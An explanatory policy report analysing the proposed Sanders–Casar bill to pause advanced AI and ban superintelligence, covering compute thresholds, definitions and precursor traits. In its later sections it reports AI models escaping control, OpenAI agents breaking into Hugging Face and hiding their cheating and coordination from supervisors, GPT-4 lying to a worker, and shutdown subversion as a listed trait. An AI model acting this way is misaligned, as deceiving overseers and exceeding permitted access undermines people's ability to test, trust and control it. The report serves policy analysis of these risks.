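# The pause on advanced AI and the Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill

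## What the bill proposes and how it came about

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would halt the development of advanced AI systems (the pause) until a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set safety rules. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. People who break either rule would face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' first summary of the bill, compares this term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced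 dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, and to using tools such as export controls, to prevent anyone in the world from building superintelligence.

### Training, development and deployment

An AI model of the kind the bill targets is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer starts with random values, feeds the model text, has it predict the next fragment (a "token", roughly a short word), measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Training a frontier model, one at or near the best that anyone has built, repeats this process for trillions of tokens and takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The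 resulting model can do little more than continue a piece of text. The developer then rewards it for helpful answers and completed tasks, which turns it into a chatbot or an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on a computer by itself.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. A common rule of thumb for the text-prediction stage is six operations per parameter per token:

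C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations. That is just under the threshold of 10^25 operations at which a system would count as advanced, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

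Because an automatic search sets the model's parameters, a developer cannot simply read them to learn what the model will do. The developer finds out mostly by testing the finished model, and tests miss some behaviors. When AI executives concede that they do not fully understand their systems, this is usually what they mean.

The Sanders–Casar bill would restrict both the development and the deployment of advanced AI. Development is the whole process of building a model, including testing, and deployment is putting the model to use, such as by selling access to it. A rule against deployment alone would let a company build a dangerous system as long as it kept the system on its own servers, while a rule against development stops the training run. The bill would bar everyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. After the pause, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban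 proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a company would have to submit a plan to the department before building an advanced system and win final approval before releasing it to the public.

AI companies use their newest models for their own coding and research before any customer sees them, which could count as late development or early deployment. Sanders and Casar use both terms in the summary without defining them, so which one applies would depend on the definitions in the statute.

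In their first summary, the sponsors promised only a "cabinet-level federal agency". Three weeks later they proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence by name. In *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Barrett (2026) reported it as a Cabinet-level department that would police the industry. A "cabinet-level" agency need not be a department, since presidents have also given Cabinet rank to the heads of other bodies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. The executive branch of the US government has fifteen departments, including State, Treasury and Energy. Only Congress can create one, and it last did so in 2002, with Homeland Security. The president nominates the secretary who runs a department, and the Senate votes on the nominee.

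### From the August letter to the September text

Sanders had been calling for limits on advanced AI since at least the spring. On May 11, ahead of talks between President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he called for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, which he described as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) lists all his requests, including shared "redlines" for dangerous AI behaviour. On August 10, Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause development voluntarily and telling them that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not.

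They did not pause, and on September 3 Sanders and Casar announced the bill. The same day, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning in every area. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported both events and noted that the full text of the bill had not yet been released.

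Much of the coverage wrongly reported that the bill had been introduced. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, both gave the date of introduction as Thursday, September 3. The sponsors had published only a press release and a two-page summary. The release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to "forthcoming legislation" in its first sentence. A week later, Sanders was still saying that he would "soon be introducing" the bill, in a statement that Common Dreams quoted.

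The text and a section-by-section summary followed on Wednesday, September 23. The sponsors gave the bill first to the Associated Press, whose story ran as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) and included endorsements from AI company employees and a warning that the bill faced long odds in Congress. The September 23 documents are a better guide to the bill than the September 3 summary, which has no threshold for an advanced system and doesn't mention the charter, the permission a company would need from the department after the pause. Stan found both in the later documents. The definition of superintelligence may also have changed. The early version covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance over a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. In Stan's paraphrase of the later version,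 a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

The bill's text was published on September 23, but its formal introduction that day is plausible rather than certain. To introduce a bill in Congress, a member submits it, the chamber's clerks give it a number, and it goes to a committee. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has a number (S. 4214), a date (March 25) and a referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Stan writes that Sanders and Casar introduced the new bill on Wednesday, September 23. Roll Call, which specializes in covering Congress, used the word "unveiled" and described the proposal that afternoon as "as-yet unnumbered". The bill numbers and the committees remain unconfirmed.

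### Why the sponsors want a pause

In the September 3 release, Sanders says the people who run the biggest AI companies publicly admit that they "do not fully understand the technology" and are losing control of it. He argues that it would therefore be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. He does not name or quote any executives there.

Other documents name and quote industry leaders, whose statements are more qualified. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from March, quotes three of them. Elon Musk of xAI said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on much the same condition. Staff at AI companies have gone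 further than their leaders. Sanders quotes scientists at the companies warning of a "real risk" that capabilities will outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wanted the US government to support an international effort to pace development.

This is good evidence that people who build AI are worried about where it is going, but weaker evidence that they have already lost control of it, since people can switch off a system they don't fully understand. Hassabis and Amodei also attached a condition that a US-only pause would not meet.

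As evidence of loss of control, the sponsors cite events from the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported incidents in which models had escaped their control, and OpenAI reported that its model had broken into another company's systems during a safety exercise. Researchers also used AI to create new viruses that summer. The OpenAI incident is the strongest support for the bill as drafted, because it happened in testing, with no customer involved, and a law that only screened models before public release would have come too late. The viruses support the bill less clearly. Researchers made them on purpose with existing AI, and Sanders himself says the danger is that such work could fall into "the wrong hands". That is at least as much an argument for controlling who may use current systems as for halting work on future ones.

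Roll Call reported that Sanders told reporters on September 23 he feared AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and that he also worried about democratic institutions and the financial system.

Casar instead emphasizes the lack of regulation. He complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and he rejects the idea that companies should set limits according to their own tolerance for risk, arguing that no other industry works that way. His argument rests on the premise that a private company should not decide how much risk everyone else will bear, so it does not depend on a catastrophe being likely. Sanders makes the same point when he says that the future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

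### The companies' promises to halt

The sponsors also say the bill would hold the companies to commitments they have already made. Sanders quoted three in the August letter. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with its safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" if a frontier model reached its "critical risk threshold" and the company could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI said the same year that if capabilities reached a "critical" level, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place.

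All three promises were conditional, and under a voluntary policy the company itself judges whether the condition holds. Sanders told the three executives that capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold", citing a remark by the head of the CIA, who compared AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". That comparison may describe the stakes fairly, but none of the companies had set it as the test, so a company could reject Sanders's conclusion without openly breaking its promise. People who share Casar's view of voluntary commitments will see this as the whole problem with them.

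Sanders relies on 2025 wording for the promises by Meta and OpenAI, and neither his letter nor the September release establishes that this wording was still in force when he invoked it. OpenAI's conduct that summer offers some evidence of what restraint looked like in practice. Axios reported that the company chose in early August to slow the release of Astra. OpenAI then released it on September 3, so it had delayed a deployment by some weeks, which is much less than halting development.

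On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause by replacing the Responsible Scaling Policy that contained it with what Anthropic (2026) calls a "comprehensive rewrite". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the change as the policy's most significant update yet. Firstpost reported that the company had confirmed to Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by" the commitment, and that it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Sanders urged Amodei to stand by his words in August, more than five months after Anthropic had withdrawn them. The letter correctly dates the pledge to 2023 but does not mention the withdrawal.

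The company's reasons bear on the case for a law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 8, describes a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them stopped to work on safety while the others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

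Part of the old pledge survives. Anthropic has adopted a set of commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Since April, its policy has also stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though this does not oblige it to pause.

One can read all this as a company finding reasons to drop an inconvenient promise. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee quoted by Common Dreams, said more bluntly that developers who believe their technology could cause human extinction keep building it because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. But companies that will not stop alone might stop together under a rule that binds them all. If this collective-action argument is sound, it supports the bill's sponsors more than a kept promise would have. Anthropic itself says that the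 best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern every relevant frontier developer. The same reasoning applies between countries, however, and an American statute binds only one of them. Casar acknowledged on September 23 that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected for this reason to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

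## Which AI systems the pause would cover

The pause would apply to advanced AI systems. Stan, paraphrasing the bill's section-by-section summary, describes these as systems "trained on 10^25 or more operations", meaning at least ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. Whether a system counts as advanced depends only on the amount of computation used to train it, regardless of its purpose or safety record. The bill's ban on superintelligence is instead based on what a system can do.

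Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. Published figures for specialized biology models support his claim. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale described in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, took roughly twice as many. Developers could keep building models of this size during the pause, but not a general-purpose chatbot whose training exceeded the threshold, even if it was good at medicine.

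### Estimating training compute

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter per token. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

Take two hypothetical models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. One has 70 billion parameters and the other has 405 billion:

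6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

Training the smaller model takes 63% of the threshold amount of computation, and training the larger one takes 3.6 times that amount. Both closely resemble models that Meta released in 2024. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its 405-billion-parameter model, on slightly more text. The amount of training text matters as well as the model's size, so the 70-billion-parameter model would also exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

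Someone who knows the hardware can estimate the total in another way, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and by the speed each chip actually achieves. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40% of that speed. The runs would then take:

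| Training compute | 10,000 H100 chips | 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 (70 billion parameters) | 18 days | under 2 days |
| 10^25 (the threshold) | 29 days | 3 days |
| 3.6 × 10^25 (405 billion parameters) | 105 days | 11 days |

A run at the threshold uses about 7 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That is far beyond a university lab's usual budget but small for a leading AI company. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 of these chips in one data center in 2024.

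The two methods can give different counts. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can increase the number of operations by as much as a third. A model that took 8 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb could therefore have taken more than 10^25 on the hardware. Its developer would need a precise counting rule to know whether the run was legal.

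Many newer models also use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate of training computation should count only the parameters in use, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model well over the threshold.

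### Existing models and other legal thresholds

The research organization Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. Developers were already announcing about two such models a month in 2024, and the total has grown since June 2025. Many of Epoch's figures are estimates, because leading companies often keep their parameter and token counts secret. Outsiders have to infer these counts from hardware, spending or performance, so the department would need the companies' own records.

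*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. The 10^25 threshold, which only GPT-4 crossed in early 2023, would then cover a large group of models, many of them well behind the best.

Other legislators have used the same kind of threshold, with milder consequences:

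| Law or bill | Threshold in operations | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 or more | Development stops until the department is staffed and has set rules |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025 Senate bill) | More than 10^26 | The developer must take part in a federal testing program |
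| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | The developer has similar duties to those in California |

The Sanders–Casar bill therefore combines the lowest threshold in the table with the heaviest consequence. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations without becoming a frontier developer under California law, but the same training run would be a crime during the pause. The European law uses the same threshold as the bill, but only to start an inquiry. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the European Commission can apply the rules to a smaller model that does.

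The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is the closest American precedent because it uses the same term, "advanced artificial intelligence system". It defines the term by a threshold of 10^26 operations and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition by rule. The European Commission can amend its own threshold, and a California agency must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the state's definitions.

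The Department of Artificial Intelligence could change the 10^25 threshold only if the statute gave it that power, because an American agency cannot change a number that Congress has fixed. Even with that power, it could do little during the pause. The department would first have to be set up and then carry out a rulemaking, in which an agency proposes a rule, takes public comment and issues the final version. The pause would be ending by the time the department finished its main safety rules. An adjustable threshold would matter more after the pause, when it would determine which companies needed a charter.

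### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The threshold "trained on 10^25 or more operations" is easy to apply to a model that one company trains once, from scratch, but most models have a more complicated history.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually on examples of a particular task. If a hospital fine-tunes the 405-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of medical text, the extra training takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than a hundredth of one percent of the original training. If the law counts all the computation in the model's history, the hospital has developed an advanced AI system during the pause. If the law counts only new computation, the hospital has not, but an AI company could repeatedly add 9 × 10^24 operations to its best existing model in separate training runs.

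Other lawmakers and regulators have tried to cover large modifications without covering small ones. The 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress counts as a developer anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, which would probably spare the hospital but leaves a court to decide what is substantial. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 3.6 × 10^25 is 1.2 × 10^25, about 5,000 times what the hospital used. If Congress used a compute threshold for the pause, it would also need to count successive modifications together, or companies could stay under the threshold by splitting a large modification into pieces.

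Reinforcement learning makes the counting rule more important. In this stage the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely. This was once a small finishing step, but xAI said in 2025 that it had run it for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale", meaning on the scale of the original text-prediction stage. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model did the same, the model's total would double to 1.26 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold. California's law expressly counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original run. A careful definition would also specify whether to count the computation used to generate attempts, including those the developer discards.

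### Distilled models and extra computation at run time

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the computation. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of text and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student on them. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter per token, and training the student takes another 2.4 × 10^23. The total is less than half the threshold of 10^25 operations. It exceeds the threshold only if the law also counts the computation used to train the teacher.

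That last rule would be hard to defend in general, since much new training data contains text that large models generated. But leaving out the teacher would be worse for the sponsors' purpose. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to train several small students, and reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act that June, it addressed the problem with a separate rule, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own computation cost more than $5 million.

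A training threshold also leaves out the computation used to run the finished model. A user can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation per puzzle. Its training compute was the same for both scores.

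Running a popular model for all its users can easily take more computation than training it did. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the totals match once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 45 trillion tokens. Counting this computation towards the threshold would make little sense, because a model would become "advanced" just by being popular. But the computation does give the model extra ability, and a company that could not train a larger model during the pause would have good reason to use its chips this way.

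### Models already trained and open-weight models

In their first summary, Sanders and Casar describe a pause on "advanced AI development". Under that wording, a company could keep selling a model of any size that it had finished before the pause, as long as it stopped improving the model. After the pause, Stan reports, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter. Sales of existing models might therefore be less restricted during the pause than after it, unless the statute provides for older systems.

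The bill's separate ban on precursor characteristics, the traits it treats as signs of approaching superintelligence, could take those older systems off the market much sooner. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the official text of the bill, S. 5493. No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of the listed traits, and "deploy" includes a company's internal use. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The article notes that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is accurate, the ban would cover models already in use.

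A press release is not a legal finding, and a court might hold that speeding up some research tasks does not amount to automating the process. Possession is a more awkward problem because it does not depend on when someone trained the model. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Meta released its 405-billion-parameter model this way in 2024, and neither Meta nor the department could recall the copies. The pause would presumably not affect a person who only kept a copy, though fine-tuning it might count as development. But if the model had a precursor trait, keeping the file could be illegal.

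### Whether compute is a good trigger

The most serious objection to a fixed compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 a little over two years from now, and a system with that capability would fall below the threshold.

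DeepSeek-V3 fits the estimate well. Epoch puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the bill's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, is a better model and was trained with about a sixth as much compute.

More recent evidence suggests that the rate may be rising. Reason reports that in early November 2026 the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with most of the acceleration due to the use of AI in research and development. This estimate doesn't directly measure training efficiency, since models also improve when companies spend more on them. But if the halving time fell to four months, a tenfold reduction would take 13 months.

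Some models below the threshold already have worrying abilities. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the team had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the models' original training data. Still, a general threshold of 10^25 operations does not protect against a specialized model that needs far fewer. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

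A pause would push developers to get more ability from the same amount of compute. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish a run just under the threshold every three days, and its researchers would have a strong incentive to make the model from each run as capable as possible. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Sara Hooker, 2024) argues more generally that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for such thresholds to work as governments currently use them.

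The case for compute is mostly practical. A pause on development has to apply before a dangerous system exists, but a model's abilities can't be tested until it exists. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before they start it, because they have to reserve the chips. The run also leaves evidence in chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills. A number gives people who could go to prison for 20 years much fairer warning than a phrase like "advanced capabilities" would. Compute also tracks ability, though loosely. With similar methods and data, a model trained with ten times as much computation is reliably better at predicting text and usually better at other tasks. A fixed threshold can therefore still stop the largest runs, which are the most likely to produce something new, although the smaller models it lets through will become more capable over time.

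*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute on largely the same grounds, but as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. It argues that regulators should not use compute alone to decide what a developer must do about the risks. The European law works roughly this way. Under the pause, crossing the threshold would be enough for a model to be covered, so a harmless model at 2 × 10^25 operations would have to wait along with a dangerous one.

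For systems under 10^25, the bill relies on its ban on precursor characteristics, which Reason describes as applying to any system that shows a listed trait. The ban partly answers the objection about falling costs, because a small model that could help design biological weapons would be illegal regardless of its training compute. But it gives up the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that developers can tell before training whether a system is covered. A developer below the threshold might discover a forbidden trait only by testing its model, after it had built an illegal system.

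## Which systems would stay banned after the pause

Once the pause ended, the department could start approving advanced AI, but it could not charter a system that meets the bill's definition of superintelligence, because the statute itself would ban it. The same appears to hold for any system with one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Only another act of Congress could lift these bans. The precursor ban matters more in the near term, because it may cover chatbots that companies already sell.

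### The definition of superintelligence

The bill would count a system as superintelligent if it outperformed humans widely enough or if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Neither test depends on whether people can control the system. Sanders told the Associated Press that he feared a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", but the bill would also ban a perfectly obedient system that met the first test.

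Sanders and Casar set out both tests in their September 3 summary. The Associated Press, Stan and Roll Call described the later version, which differs in several ways:

| | September 3 summary | September 23 text, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Level of performance | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Most domains or tasks |
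| Systems that fall short | Covered if someone could easily modify them to reach that level | Not mentioned |
| Takeover | Disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

Dropping "match" would take artificial general intelligence, which equals human reasoning without surpassing it, out of the permanent ban. Under the September 3 wording, a system that drew level with people would be illegal forever, as would OpenAI's Astra if Greg Brockman was right about it. Under the later wording, the department could in principle give the developer a charter. (The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill also has the "match or exceed" wording, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.)

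The difference between matching and exceeding human experts could soon matter. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. But the difference may be very small in practice. Software that reviews contracts as well as a good lawyer will usually do it in minutes, at any hour and in dozens of languages. If "cognitive performance" includes speed, that software already exceeds the lawyer.

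The change from "a broad range" to "most" also narrows the ban, though someone would have to decide what to count. Suppose the department lists 500 tasks in ten domains, with 300 of the tasks in mathematics, programming, law and medicine. A system that beats people at 260 of those 300 tasks and at nothing else is better than people at 52% of all the tasks, but in at most four of the ten domains. It would probably qualify, because Stan gives the test as most "domains or tasks", but it would not if the list had fewer programming problems.

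The choice of which humans to compare AI with matters even more. Leading models already beat the average adult at law exams, translation and programming, and the average adult's score would be easy to beat in most other subjects people study from books. A standard based on specialists in each field would be much harder to meet. Sanders's phrase from May, "an artificial mind smarter than any human", sets the highest standard. News accounts of the bill refer only to human performance or human cognitive ability, which could mean any of these.

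The phrase about easy modification may still be in the definition, since a reporter condensing it could well have left the phrase out. Without the phrase, a company could train a system that exceeds human performance and then train it further to refuse most difficult tasks. The version the department tested would not meet the definition, although a little fine-tuning could restore the system's abilities. The phrase would bring such a system under the definition, but it would also make the developer of an open-weight model responsible for changes that other people could make to it.

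The takeover test does not require broad ability, so a system could meet it while being worse than people at most things. The early wording could even have covered a hacking or propaganda system that threatened only the US government. Proving that a system meets the test would be hard because nobody can run the full experiment. The department would have to infer this from partial tests, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers, obtain money or break into a network. A model might do each of these and still be unable to combine them into a plan that works against human resistance.

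### The precursor characteristics

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason, and lists six. Reason identifies two of them, and Roll Call another three. Each leaves a question of interpretation:

| Trait | What the department or a court would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | How much of the work, and how much acceleration? |
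| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Does it count if the computer's owner has asked for a security test? |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | More help than what: a search engine, a textbook, an older model? |
| Deceiving humans | Does a lie in a game or a story count? |
| Modifying its own functions | Does this mean its parameters, or also the software around them? |

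The sixth trait may be resistance to being switched off. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar named "subverting shutdown commands" as a dangerous capability, along with unauthorized cyberattacks.

Automated research comes first on the list and has the clearest connection to superintelligence. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains how one could lead to the other. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but a company that had automated their work could run many copies of the system in parallel, which might be like hiring millions more. Those copies would help build a better system, the company would then copy that one, and years of progress could take months. The cycle could slow because each further discovery may take more effort than the last and some tasks may be hard to automate. GovAI thinks preliminary evidence suggests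 the cycle would overcome both obstacles. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar warning in September, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

Deception and self-modification matter because they undermine testing. Test results are unreliable if a model deceives its testers, and they may no longer apply if the model can change its own functions.

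Weapons design and hacking fit the definition less well. A model that can help design a nerve agent is no closer to outperforming people in most domains, though it may be closer to meeting the takeover test. The sponsors could justify banning such models by the harm they might do, without calling them precursors.

### An outright ban or a list of warning signs

According to Stan, the section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a "warning sign to watch for", which suggests the department would monitor the trait and decide case by case how to respond. Roll Call instead describes a ban on systems that display the traits, and reports that Casar drew attention to the ban.

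The bill's text, as Reason describes it, supports Roll Call's account, since a system would be illegal if it displayed even one of the six traits. A summary cannot override a statute, so the ban would prevail if the two conflicted. They may not conflict, since the department would have to watch for the traits to enforce a ban on them.

The approach seems to have become stricter since September 3. The sponsors' first summary had the department "supervise the removal" of dangerous capabilities, but required superintelligence to be destroyed. A developer whose model turned out to have a forbidden trait could presumably have repaired it. A ban on possession leaves no obvious time for repairs, because the developer would be breaking the law while making them. The statute would need a grace period, or an exception for work under the department's supervision, to allow removal.

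If the six traits are only examples, the phrase "could lead to" is also a problem, because a longer memory or a faster chip could lead to superintelligence. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids, so a judge would have good reason to limit prosecutors to the six traits.

### Whether current models already qualify

Del Schlangen argues in the Reason article that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier laboratories have today. Schlangen cites the sponsors' September press release, in which they say that current models can automate research and "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", another trait on the list. Schlangen concedes that people could argue over what counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but thinks the meaning of "automate" is not open to the same dispute. Schlangen also objects more broadly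 that the bill would punish people for what a system might do, before it has harmed anyone.

The automation trait is the capacity to automate "the process" of AI research and development, which is more than automating some of the tasks within it. The article gives too little weight to this distinction. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. Despite this very rapid change, people were still closely involved in about three-quarters of Anthropic's research and development work.

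The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between delegating tasks to AI, automating a whole process and setting off an intelligence explosion, and argues that evidence for one does not establish the next. He notes that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. He adds that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and release products only moderately faster. He expects researchers to remain a bottleneck because they will keep the work that nobody can specify as a task.

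Schlangen has a better case under the phrase "greatly accelerate." According to Patel, METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that progress there on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. If AI caused just over half of that increase, it made progress about a third faster than it would otherwise have been (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33), and if it caused all of it, twice as fast. A jury could reasonably call either one a great acceleration. Narayanan's argument may also soon be out of date, since Patel thinks AI could equal the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

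The evidence on deception is more direct. More than a thousand agents took part in the safety exercise in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios. The agents were looking for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Any sensible definition of deceiving humans would probably include this.

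Milder deception is routine and goes back years. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4, which described the model's tests and risks, includes a trial in which the model needed a worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model falsely told the worker that it had a vision impairment. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in typical conversations were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for its earlier model o3. Even after cutting the rate by more than half, a developer would still have a model that displays the trait.

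Read literally, the ban would cover even harmless programs. Pluribus, a poker program that researchers at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University described in 2019, cost less than $150 in computing to train and beat professional players partly by bluffing. A court would probably exclude it, reasoning that bluffing at cards could not lead to superintelligence. A court would find it much harder to exclude a general-purpose model that hides its actions from its supervisors.

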